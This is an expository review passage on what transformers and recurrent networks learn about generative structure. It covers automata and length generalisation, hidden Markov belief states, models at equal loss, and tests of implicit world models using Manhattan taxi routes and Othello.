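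C-RASP can compare counts, so it can express whether a string contains more a's than b's, but it cannot express parity or the flip-flop. Both are components in the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition of automata. A transformer can therefore represent each component in a single layer at a fixed length but may still fail to learn a version that works at every length. The boundary is hard to guess by inspection. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on strings of up to 150 performed very differently on strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa than on strings built from ab and aabb.

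A learner restricted to small automata needs far less data. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) shows that a learner that knows the target has at most n states can identify the automaton from inputs of length up to 2n − 2. For parity, which needs two states, inputs of up to two symbols are enough. The transformers in the 2022 experiments saw inputs of length 40 and still had not learned a rule that held reliably at length 50 or 100.

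Not every recurrent network learns every automaton, despite the LSTM's success. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) trained a newer family of recurrent models on inputs of up to 40 symbols and tested them on up to 500. Mamba and another model with a simplified state update struggled on five-object automata, as theory predicts, while models with a richer update did well.

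*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports that even an LSTM can become less accurate on that harder task as strings get longer. Its LSTM was right on 99.9% of strings at length 40 but 85.8% at length 1000, and none of its transformers was right on any string of length 100 or more. A table of the transitions that occurred in the training strings was exact at every length tested. The paper's sweeping claims about minds and machines call for caution, and the table was easy to build because the training strings displayed the states. Still, the comparison shows that a structured model with the right form works at any length once its training data has included every transition.

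### Irrelevant context in chain of thought

Modern language models often use a more general version of the scratchpad called chain of thought, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. This gets around a depth limit that *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes. Each update to the state pushes its representation into a deeper layer, where shallower layers cannot use it, but the model can write the state out and feed it back in at the first layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn some state-tracking tasks this way through ordinary gradient training, though how far it generalises to longer problems depends on the task's algebraic structure.

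But a written chain of thought also gives the model more text in which to find a shortcut. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training on the same worked solutions. A chain-of-thought model reads the entire solution so far. A recursive model opens a fresh context for each subproblem, containing only what belongs to that subproblem, and passes back only the answer.

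Their theorem is about rules that fit the training data, where a rule's length is the number of bits needed to describe it. Let x be the full sequence and Π(x) the part that determines the correct next item. Suppose a rule f fits all the training sequences and is shorter than every rule that fits them using Π(x) alone. Then for at least one training sequence x, f gives the right answer when shown x but a wrong answer when shown only Π(x).

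The proof is by contradiction. Suppose f gave the same answer on Π(x) as on x for every training sequence. Then f would also fit the data when it read only the relevant parts. This would make f one of the rules it is supposed to be shorter than, so f would have to be shorter than itself.

So the shorter rule must use something outside the relevant part, and it breaks when the surrounding text changes while the subproblem stays the same. It can fail even on a familiar subproblem posed on its own. If the training data include every subproblem in isolation, a strictly shorter rule of this kind cannot exist, although a model could still learn an equally short one that depends on context. The theorem does not imply that gradient training finds the shortest rule, so experiments are needed to determine whether real networks behave this way.

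Yang and colleagues tested this with nested arithmetic that keeps only the last digit of each result. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares it to get 6 (the last digit of 16), and adds 1 to get 7. Both models used the same six-layer transformer and trained only on solutions of up to 595 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers, with lengths as multiples of that limit.

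| Length of solution | Recursive model | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.0 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1.0–1.25 | 99.3 | 79.0 |
| 1.25–1.5 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 2.0–2.5 | 98.6 | 10.6 |
| 3.0–5.0 | 92.4 | 10.1 |
| Over 5.0 | 76.4 | 9.7 |

The two are equally accurate within the training range. This agrees with another result in the paper, that a chain-of-thought transformer can imitate the recursive rule with only a constant factor more parameters. At more than twice the training length, the chain-of-thought model is about as accurate as guessing one of ten digits at random.

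Yang and colleagues also planted shortcuts in the training data, because poor accuracy on long solutions does not by itself prove that a model used one. In one experiment, a value returned by a deeply nested step always equalled the final answer during training. The chain-of-thought model answered every ordinary test question correctly. On questions where the two values differed, its accuracy fell to 7.0%, and it gave the planted value 92.7% of the time. The recursive model, which had no access to that value, still scored 87.3%. In another experiment, the answer during training depended on whether its position in the text was odd or even, and the chain-of-thought model learned to use the position. Across six such experiments, the chain-of-thought model scored between 0.3% and 14.7% when the planted shortcut no longer worked, while the recursive model scored between 86.0% and 99.7%.

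These experiments show that a model will take a shortcut that always works in training, but not how often ordinary chains of thought contain such a shortcut. The recursive model also had an advantage, because its designers chose in advance which text was relevant to each step. That choice partly serves the same purpose as a structured model's form, and it protects the model only on subproblems like those it has seen. The model's accuracy fell on the longest solutions, where some subproblems were longer than any in training.

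## Hidden Markov sources and grammars

Unlike a finite automaton, a hidden Markov model changes state at random, so someone who sees only its output can only assign a probability to each state. Researchers who build such a source can still calculate its entropy, so they can train a network until its loss is close to the minimum and then check whether it also tracks the hidden states.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

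For each symbol x, a hidden Markov model has a table of numbers T⁽ˣ⁾. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. An observer who knows these tables can keep a belief state η, a row of probabilities with one entry for each hidden state. On seeing x, the observer updates it by Bayes' rule:

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, which equals the probability the observer had assigned to x. The belief state contains all the information in the past symbols that is relevant to future ones, as the current state does in an automaton.

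Much of the research uses a source called mess3, which has three states and three symbols, A, B and C. In its usual setting it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's own symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other symbols with probability 0.075.

An observer of mess3 begins with a belief of one third in each state. If the first symbol is A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next symbol is B, the observer first accounts for a possible change of state, which puts the probability of state 1 at 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725 and that of each other state at 0.11375. Multiplying these by the probability that each state emits B gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085. Dividing by their sum, 0.1632, gives the new belief, (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The belief in state 2 would have been 0.85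 if B had come first, so the earlier A still has a large effect.

The probabilities of three hidden states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each new symbol shrinks the whole triangle towards one corner. After many symbols, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself.

Most of this pattern has little effect on the loss. The best predictor that uses only the last symbol has a loss of 1.237 bits per symbol, against 1.585 for uniform guessing. Using the last two symbols lowers the loss to 1.173 bits, and using the last three lowers it to 1.151. A network could therefore come close to the minimum loss using only the last three symbols.

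### Belief states in a transformer's activations

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer on mess3 sequences with a context window of ten symbols. The final layer had 64 activations at each position, which are numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input. They fitted a linear probe, a small predictor trained to read a quantity out of a model's activations, to map these 64 numbers to the correct belief state.

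The probe's outputs reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and lower loss was associated with more accurate beliefs. The fractal also appeared when the experimenters fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the probe sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so a linear probe cannot produce the fractal from just any set of activations.

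A second, harder test uses a source that repeatedly emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the two differ, without marking where a block begins. This is the earlier source of coin flips and parity digits, with blocks of three digits instead of 100. The parity rule now lowers the entropy from 1 bit per digit to two thirds of a bit, compared with a reduction of 0.01 bits per digit for blocks of 100. The network learned the source even though no pair of digits is correlated. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that a model needs a detectable pairwise correlation, but this result shows that their argument cannot hold for every source.

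An observer of this source can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Someone who knows that a block is about to begin expects 0 and 1 equally, and so does someone who has just seen the block's first digit. A network that kept only the information needed to predict the next digit could merge these two states. Shai and colleagues found that the transformer kept such states distinct. Distances between the beliefs read out of the network agreed much better with distances between the true beliefs (R² of 0.95) than with distances between next-digit predictions (0.31). Reading out the beliefs required combining activations from all the layers, because no single layer, including the final one, contained the whole pattern.

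The distinctions are worth keeping because they affect later predictions. If a recurrent network predicts as well as possible, its internal state provably contains everything about the past that matters for the whole future. This theorem does not carry over directly to transformers, which can look back at earlier symbols, so for them the experiment is better evidence than the theory.

This is good evidence that next-item training can produce more structure than predicting the next item requires. But low loss doesn't guarantee a linear encoding of beliefs, since a transformer with hand-set weights can predict the exclusive-or source perfectly without one. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule or whether it uses the encoded beliefs. Their sources had at most five states and three symbols.

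### Longer training and several sources at once

Longer training can test whether beliefs keep becoming more accurate as loss falls. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on mess3 for 10 million steps each, ten times as long as in the 2024 experiment. Only the amount of training varied, and with it the amount of fresh data. Every network had about 142,000 parameters, so the study provides no evidence about larger models.

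Excess loss and the probe's belief error both fell smoothly, each roughly as a power of the number of training steps. When one network was trained further, to 100 million steps, its belief error stopped falling, rose, and then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts therefore claims smooth improvement only for about the first 30 million steps.

One possible explanation is that the network was settling on something close to the correct beliefs but slightly different, because a finite transformer cannot compute them exactly. Let γ(n) be the activations after n steps, α the point they approach, and β = α + δ the point that would encode the exact beliefs. If the squared distance to α shrinks as An⁻ᴱ, the squared distance to β is

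‖β − γ(n)‖² = An⁻ᴱ − 2(γ(n) − α)·δ + ‖δ‖²

Early in training the first term dominates, and the error falls as a power law. Late in training only ‖δ‖² remains, which gives the plateau. In between, the activations may pass close to β on their way to α, which would produce the dip. The formula has the right shape, but a simple version of it did not fit the measured curve. The study also establishes only a correlation between the two errors, a limitation noted in the paper.

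The two mess3 experiments provide little evidence about unfamiliar contexts. Ten-symbol sequences allow 29,524 different contexts, so a complete table of correct predictions would need about 59,000 numbers, fewer than half the network's parameters. Nearly every test sequence also appeared many times in training. The orderly arrangement of beliefs is interesting because the network could have reached the minimum loss with a table instead. The loss also did not require the star-shaped graph stored in a network's weights.

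A table becomes impractical when several sources run at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent sources in parallel, three of them mess3, and merged their outputs into one symbol from an alphabet of 432. Nothing in the data showed that a symbol such as 347 stood for five separate outputs. The belief about each source's hidden state varies in two dimensions. A network could represent the five beliefs separately, in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, or represent one joint belief over every combination of hidden states, in 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

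After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations, down from about 100 before training. The network also stored the five beliefs in nearly perpendicular directions. The main network had only 120 activations at each position, too few for the full 242 dimensions. That limit does not explain why it used so few dimensions, because a network with 480 activations at each position gave similar results.

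Tracking the beliefs separately loses no information as long as the sources are independent given the observed symbols. To break this condition, the experimenters replaced some symbols with random ones. An observer who cannot tell whether a symbol is genuine must doubt its evidence about all five sources together. This makes the five beliefs correlated, and tracking them separately discards the correlations. At every noise level, the transformers still came to use about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when the noise was light, but when it was heavy they later expanded into more dimensions and predicted better.

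This inductive bias is useful when the world consists of separate parts. Under noise, it leads the network to first learn a simplified model of the source that predicts fairly well but omits real structure, although further training corrected this here. The experiments concern how the network arranges its beliefs. They do not retest whether it keeps distinctions that aren't needed to predict the next symbol, because each belief in these sources corresponds to a different prediction.

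### Transformers compared with recurrent networks

The belief update needs only the old belief and one new symbol, so it suits a recurrent network, as an automaton's transition rule does. *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (Hu, Liu and Jin, 2024) compared transformers with recurrent networks on hidden Markov models and several variants, and found that transformers learned them less well. The longest sequence a transformer could learn depended on the transformer's depth and on the type and complexity of the source.

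Transformers can represent a solution here, as they can for automata, so the difficulty lies elsewhere. After many symbols, the belief is the starting belief multiplied by a long product of tables, one per symbol, and then rescaled. A network can multiply these tables in pairs, as it can combine the steps of an automaton, and Hu and colleagues prove that logarithmic depth is again enough to approximate a hidden Markov model. In practice, their transformers learned longer sequences and made smaller errors when trained with a form of chain of thought, but training took longer.

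These findings are compatible with the fractals in the mess3 network, which had four layers and handled at most ten symbols. Shai and colleagues cite later work reporting that recurrent networks represent the same belief states. But only small recurrent networks closely matched the transformers in the five-source experiment. Larger ones and LSTMs spread their activations over more dimensions and did not clearly settle on ten.

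A transformer can also predict a hidden Markov source well by a simpler method. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that the smallest transformer that could reliably learn one source with three states and three symbols had a single layer with one attention head. Its attention fell mostly on the last few symbols, and its output weights almost equalled those of the best linear predictor that reads the last eight. Widening the linear predictor's window beyond about six symbols made little difference to the match.

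This network adds up a separate contribution from each recent symbol, without carrying a belief forward. When the influence of past symbols fades quickly, this method increases the loss very little. A probe might still recover approximate beliefs from the network, because the recent symbols largely determine them. The mess3 fractal is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of belief updating. The exclusive-or source is harder to explain this way, because no sum of separate contributions from two bits gives their exclusive-or.

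Dai and colleagues also gave sequences from 75 hidden Markov sources to 12 pretrained language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Without further training, the models' predictions generally approached the best possible as the sequence grew towards 4,096 symbols. They then replaced some of a model's activations with those from a different sequence to test whether its prediction would change to match. In the early layers of Qwen3-1.7B, a probe could read the correct belief where states changed slowly and symbols were noisy, but replacing the activations had no such effect. OLMo-2-1B predicted these sources poorly even though a probe could read the correct belief, so a probe can find a quantity that the model does not use. Replacing the estimate of a short-window predictor had the most consistent effect on Qwen's predictions. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models approximate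 the optimal method with a window of recent symbols, even where older symbols would lower the loss.

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) describes another approximation. The model must infer from a sequence how much each of several past positions influences the next symbol. The exact Bayesian answer has no closed formula, and trained three-layer transformers behaved like a single step of an iterative method that starts from equal weights. This one-step estimate agrees with the exact answer to first order. Deeper networks performed about as well as several steps of the method.

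### Many models with the lowest possible loss

In all these comparisons, some of the difference between models might come from remaining excess loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) tried to rule this out in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They define a model as being in the saturation regime when its predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so that its loss equals the entropy. All models in this regime have the same loss and make the same predictions on every context in the data. They can still differ internally, which may matter when someone reuses their activations for another task.

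The models in this study predict a masked item from the items on both sides of it, not only from those before it, but their loss divides into entropy and divergence in the same way. Three artificial sources supplied the data:

- A probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that repeatedly replace one symbol with others, each with a fixed probability. The replacements form a tree whose lowest level is the sentence.
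- A hidden Markov model with randomly chosen probabilities.
- OPT, a language model, restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens.

The experimenters trained transformers with 2 million to 730 million parameters for the grammar and OPT, and LSTMs with up to 135 million for the hidden Markov model. They then tested how well a linear classifier could use each model's activations for a second task. The task was to name a hidden symbol at a certain place in the tree for the grammar, and a hidden state for the hidden Markov model. For OPT, they used an existing test of whether a sentence answers a question.

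Among models with almost the same loss, larger ones did better on the second task, by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar, 4.5 on the hidden Markov model and 2.0 on the OPT text. Accuracy also kept rising during training after the loss had stopped falling. A further experiment on the grammar compared two networks with the same 235-million-parameter architecture and a hypothetical lookup table whose activations are the correct probabilities for each masked item. One network had ordinary training, while the other had an additional objective designed to worsen performance on the second task without raising the loss.

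| Model | Loss | Task A, % correct | Task B, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Training meant to spoil the task | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The lowest possible loss is 3.196. The two trained networks are very slightly above it, and a small excess can hide a large error on rare contexts. But the lookup table has no excess loss at all and does worst on both tasks, so a difference in prediction cannot account for the ranking. The ordinary network presents the hidden symbols in a form that a linear classifier can use, and the correct probabilities alone do not. (The scores on task B may look low because a sentence need not determine its hidden symbols.)

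Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to the flatness of the loss around a solution, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Training proceeds on random samples, and these continue to push the parameters about even at the minimum, because individual items remain unpredictable. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this noise gradually moves a network towards flatter solutions of equal loss. On a third grammar task, a measure of sharpness was 8.01 for the ordinary network and 19.34 for the spoiled one, which was 5.5 points less accurate. The theorem covers plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models. (An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters.)

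In a small language of brackets, a flatter solution could be closer to the grammar. Each sentence contains equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and one bracket is masked. A network can identify the masked bracket by counting, because it must be an opening bracket if closing brackets outnumber opening ones by one. This takes only two neurons. A very wide network can also fit the same answers with many random features whose effects cancel out. Both solutions predict the masked bracket perfectly, but Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest solution has features that can also count the imbalance in any string, including strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The proof applies to a one-layer network with a squared loss, so it supports their explanation for large models but does not establish it.

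### Optimisers at equal loss

The entropy of real text is unknown, so nobody can confirm that a large language model is in the saturation regime. Researchers can still compare models at nearly the same loss. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained once with AdamW alone and once with AdamW plus a procedure called Nexus.

Language models are trained on many sources, such as code, mathematics and general text. Parameters that minimise the average loss may be close to the best parameters for each source alone, or far from them. Chen and colleagues argue that parameters close to all of them should do better on new tasks. Ordinary training adds up the gradients of several batches and then takes one step. Their method, Nexus, takes a small trial step after each batch, measures the next gradient from there, and passes the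 total displacement to AdamW. On average, this favours parameters at which gradients from different batches point the same way, and it needs almost no extra computation.

At 3 billion parameters, the loss on held-out training text was 1.606 with AdamW and 1.602 with Nexus. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was higher with Nexus, at 40.3% compared with 37.1%. Accuracy rose from 44% to 59% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but fell from 32.8% to 29.6% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

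The average gain is more trustworthy than the gain on GSM8K. With a different learning-rate schedule, Nexus scored 59% on GSM8K, compared with 60% for AdamW, though its average was still 2.4 points higher. After twice as much training, the GSM8K gain was 8 points and the average gain was 3.7. Most of the experiments used a private dataset. The proposed mechanism is also uncertain, because GSM8K showed the largest gain even though its gradients were slightly less similar to the training gradients under Nexus than under AdamW.

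Muon, a popular alternative to AdamW, did not show the same effect. It lowered the training-text loss by 0.029 and raised average accuracy by 2.3 points. But when Chen and colleagues plotted benchmark loss against training-text loss, the curves for Muon and AdamW almost coincided, so Muon's gain was about what its lower loss would predict. Combining Muon with Nexus gave worse benchmark results than combining AdamW with Nexus.

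These benchmarks measure useful ability, but they are weaker evidence about generative structure than the grammar tasks, where the experimenters knew the hidden symbols. A model may solve more mathematics problems for reasons that have little to do with how people produce text.

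## Taxi routes and the street map of Manhattan

A street map is a finite automaton. The current intersection is the state, each turn is a transition to another intersection, and a turn is legal only where a street runs that way. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether transformers trained only on lists of driving directions recover the map of Manhattan.

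The map is a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each street runs in one of eight compass directions, and no intersection has two exits in the same direction, so a starting point and a list of directions fix a single route. Each training sequence consists of an origin, a destination, the directions from one to the other, and an end marker. The marker is legal only at the destination, so a model has to track both the taxi's location and its destination. This gives the automaton about 21 million states.

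Vafa and colleagues built three datasets:

- Shortest paths (2.9 million sequences, 120 million tokens) join the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from early 2014 by the shortest route.
- Noisy shortest paths (31 million sequences, 1.7 billion tokens) do the same under 50 different sets of random delays, which imitate traffic.
- Random walks (91 million sequences, 4.7 billion tokens) start at a random intersection and take random exits for 3 to 100 steps. The destination is wherever the walk ends.

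They trained transformers of different sizes from scratch on each dataset and analysed the size that did best on held-out data, which was 89.3 million parameters for shortest paths and 1.5 billion for the other two datasets. Given origin-destination pairs absent from training, the models produced legal routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. The structured model for this task is the street map combined with a standard route-finding algorithm, and it makes no errors.

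### Legal moves without looking at the board

Earlier studies of games checked whether a model's most likely next move was legal. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model exactly recovers an automaton if and only if it correctly predicts which next items are legal in every context. But they use a game called cumulative Connect-4 to show that a model can be right in almost every context and still recover almost none of the automaton's structure.

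Two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. Suppose a model ignores the board and picks a column at random. If each column can hold up to 1,000 disks, it can have any of 1,001 heights, so all seven columns are open in (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of positions. In those positions, any column the model picks is legal.

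The median intersection in Manhattan has two exits, so a random guess among eight directions would be legal only about a quarter of the time. But many intersections have the same exits, so a model that confused two of them would still pass a test of whether its next turn is legal.

### Comparing continuations

The mistake would appear later in the route, when the streets from the two intersections diverge. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about automata, formalizes this idea. Two histories lead to the same state if the same continuations are legal after both. Otherwise, some continuation is legal after only one of them, though it may be long.

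In a tiny version of the game, there are two columns that hold two disks each. After the opening move 2, column 1 has two free spaces and column 2 has one. After the opening move 1, it is the other way round. Both positions allow either column next. The continuations 1, 1; 1, 2, 1; and 2, 1, 1 are legal after opening move 2 but illegal after opening move 1. These three make up the Myhill–Nerode boundary, which contains the continuations that separate the two positions only at their last move. The continuation 1, 1, 2 is not in the boundary because its first two moves already separate the positions.

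A model has a boundary of its own, made up of the continuations that it accepts after one history and rejects after the other, again only at the last move. Vafa and colleagues compare the two boundaries with two numbers:

- boundary recall = the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second
- boundary precision = the share of the model's boundary that is truly legal after the first history and illegal after the second

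Suppose the model's boundary for the two openings is 1, 1 and 2, 2, and it treats all other continuations the same after both openings. It has found one of the three true separating continuations, so its recall is 1/3. The continuation 2, 2 is illegal after the first opening, so the model's precision is 1/2. The model that ignores the board accepts everything after both openings, so its recall is zero.

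The distinction test applies both measures to histories that lead to different states. The compression test uses histories that lead to the same state, such as the openings (1, 2) and (2, 1) in the tiny game. The true boundary for these histories is empty, so precision is 1 if the model's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise.

Transformers give every item some probability, so the researchers had to decide what counts as accepting a sequence. In the main tests, a model accepted a sequence if it gave every item a probability above 1%. To test compression, they sampled 30 complete continuations from the model after one of two histories, checked whether it also accepted them after the other, and counted even one rejected turn as a failure.

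### Three training sets compared

The table gives the main results in per cent. The last five rows show how often a model completed a legal route when the experimenters forced it to take detours.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely next turn is legal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Probe finds current intersection | 91 | 92 | 99 |
| Compression precision | 10 | 5 | 50 |
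| Distinction precision | 35 | 37 | 99 |
| Distinction recall | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| No detours | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Random detours at 1% of turns | 69 | 52 | 99 |
| Random detours at 10% of turns | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Random detours at 75% of turns | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| Adversarial detours at 75% of turns | 0 | 0 | 51 |

The first row is rounded, and no model was perfect. The three models scored similarly on the first two measures but very differently on the compression and distinction tests. The random-walk model almost always distinguished different states, but half the time it did not treat two routes to the same state as equivalent.

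In a random detour, the experimenters replaced the model's turn with a randomly chosen legal one. In an adversarial detour, they used the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. They always left a way to reach the destination within the length limit. The average shortest-path sequence has about 38 turns, so when the chance of a detour is 1% per turn, roughly a third of rides meet one. The share of completed routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to ruin a ride. (Quanta Magazine describes this condition as blocking 1% of the streets, but the 1% is a probability that applies at every turn.)

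Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from each model's routes. They sampled 6,400 origin-destination pairs, had the models generate routes between them, and fed the routes to an algorithm that kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could. When a route contained an illegal turn, the algorithm added a false street, chosen to make as many of the following turns legal as possible. The maps contained streets with impossible directions, such as one labelled northwest that ran east, and many that would have had to pass over other streets.

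The random-walk model got 20% of these routes wrong, the shortest-path model 25%, and the noisy one 35%. These rates are much higher than on ordinary test pairs because random pairs of intersections differ from the pairs in the training data. As a control, the researchers took correct routes and randomly mislabelled turns in the same share of them as the models had got wrong. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the models' errors were not just occasional mislabelled turns. Maps drawn from familiar pairs, where over 95% of routes were legal, also contained false streets.

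The shortest-path model still gives excellent directions to a driver who never has to leave the route. Quanta Magazine makes the same point about models built from many separate heuristics, which can do a job well without a coherent map but are less robust.

### Coverage of the training data

The random-walk model did best on every compression, distinction and detour test. However, it had 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-path model, and its dataset had 39 times as many tokens, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of route type. The noisy model is a better comparison because it was as large as the random-walk model and processed more tokens during training (about 8.4 billion over five passes, compared with 4.7 billion in one), though from a third as many distinct sequences. It still did about as badly as the shortest-path model, so the kind of route seems to matter more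 than the amount of training.

A set of shortest paths contains no wrong turns and no recoveries from them. It also does little to teach a model which other exits exist, because the origin and destination determine the path, and a perfect predictor gives all its probability to one turn. On a random walk, the next turn could be any exit, so a model comes close to the minimum loss only if it knows all the exits at the current intersection. Models trained on shortest paths and on random walks may minimise their loss equally well, but the loss on random walks depends on much more of the map.

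Position matters to the loss for another reason when a random walk has a stated destination. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies walks on a square grid that must reach a fixed point after a fixed number of steps. The best possible prediction depends only on the walker's position relative to the target and the number of steps left. Transformers trained on several versions of this process developed a common representation of these quantities. Recurrent networks reached the same minimum loss without a separate representation of this kind, so the data alone did not determine how the networks represented the quantities.

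There is some direct evidence that recovery depends on coverage. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) found that models trained on shortest paths recovered from disturbances to their routes more often at turning points that were frequent in training. It concludes that the models' knowledge of the road network was probably fragmented and local.

### Othello and seating puzzles

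Vafa and colleagues made a similar comparison in Othello, using two existing transformers that had learned the game from lists of moves, one from championship games and the other from synthetic games. Both had done well on the older tests of legal moves and board positions. The state here is the board position, and different openings can lead to the same position.

| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games, 1% random detours | Legal games, 10% random detours |
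|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0 | 65 | 27 | 66 | 5 |
| Synthetic | 98 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 97 |

The synthetic model's near-perfect scores matter for the whole method because they show that an ordinary transformer can pass these tests. They also fit the coverage explanation. Vafa says in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* that random players make the bad moves that champions avoid, so their games contain the full range of possible moves.

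The third application used language models that had received no special training for the task. Three people sit in three seats, and statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" gradually rule out arrangements. The state is the set of arrangements that remain possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements determined the full arrangement, but it scored 21% on compression and 56% on distinction recall. The best compression score among the eight models was 53%, for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. (The text of the paper puts every model below 40%, which its own table contradicts.)

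This result is weaker evidence of incoherence than it looks. The researchers gave each model two equivalent lists of statements and asked, for each list, whether up to five further statements were possible. One disagreement between the two sets of answers counted as failure. If a model answered each question correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, its two answers to a question would agree 82% of the time, and all five pairs would agree only 37% of the time. A low compression score may therefore come from ordinary mistakes in reasoning about the puzzle. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

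### Thresholds and strictness

The compression test is just as strict for taxi routes. Thirty continuations of 50 turns contain 1,500 predictions in total. If one prediction in 2,000 fell on the wrong side of the threshold, again assuming independent errors, the model would fail the test more than half of the time. The random-walk model's score of 50% is therefore compatible with a very low error rate per turn. It scored 100% when the researchers compared only single next turns.

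The choice of threshold also matters more for the random-walk model than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers repeated the tests on smaller samples with different thresholds, and the model scored as follows, in per cent.

| Probability needed for acceptance | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 46 | 100 | 100 |
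| 0.01% | 79 | 100 | 97 |
| 0.0001% | 99 | 99 | 11 |

A very low threshold makes compression easy because the model accepts almost everything, and recall then collapses. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model is incoherent at every threshold. That is true in the sense that no row is perfect, but the row for 0.01% describes a model that has recovered most of the structure. The other two models never exceed 34% on recall at any of these thresholds, so the ranking is secure. (Later attacks on chess and Othello models avoid the problem by searching for positions where the model makes an illegal move.)

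The shortest-path model's low recall also stems from its training data. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give zero probability to every legal turn off the route, so it would reject most of the true boundary and score low partly because it fitted its data well. The compression test is fairer when both histories lie on shortest paths, because the best way onward from an intersection does not depend on how the taxi got there. But the researchers built the histories from random walks, discarding those with a turn to which the model gave too low a probability, and such histories need not resemble shortest paths. The detour results don't depend on a threshold and support the same conclusion.

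Both tests also require a known automaton with finitely many states, and Vafa and colleagues describe this requirement as the tests' main limitation. Members of the group later devised a different kind of test for a physical process, planetary motion.

### A map inside the random-walk model

All these tests use only a model's outputs, so they cannot distinguish between an incorrect map and a failure to track position on a correct one. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the large random-walk model and found a fairly accurate map.

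At the 18th of the model's 48 layers, the researchers could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy by comparing the model's activations with the average activations for each intersection. They also tested whether the model used this information. With a taxi one move from its destination, they edited the activations to represent a different intersection, from which the destination lay in another direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the turn that would have been correct from the substituted intersection. It never chose that turn without the edit, and edits with random intersections produced it 8% of the time.

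Streets were harder to read out, but in the random-walk model a probe could still identify the intersection reached by a legal turn with 89.2% accuracy, even at intersections left out of the probe's training. Accuracy was 23.5% for the shortest-path model and 12.2% for the noisy model. All three models had an internal signal for the direction of the destination. Removing this signal from the random-walk model reduced success on the longest trips from 94% to 23%, but 99.5% of its turns were still legal, so its ability to make legal turns is partly separate from its ability to head toward the destination.

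The two other models also scored poorly on the location measure, with only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections reliably identified. In the same two models, the probes that Vafa and colleagues trained had found the right intersection more than 90% of the time. A probe can evidently succeed even when the location code is much less orderly and, judging by the editing experiment, seldom usable.

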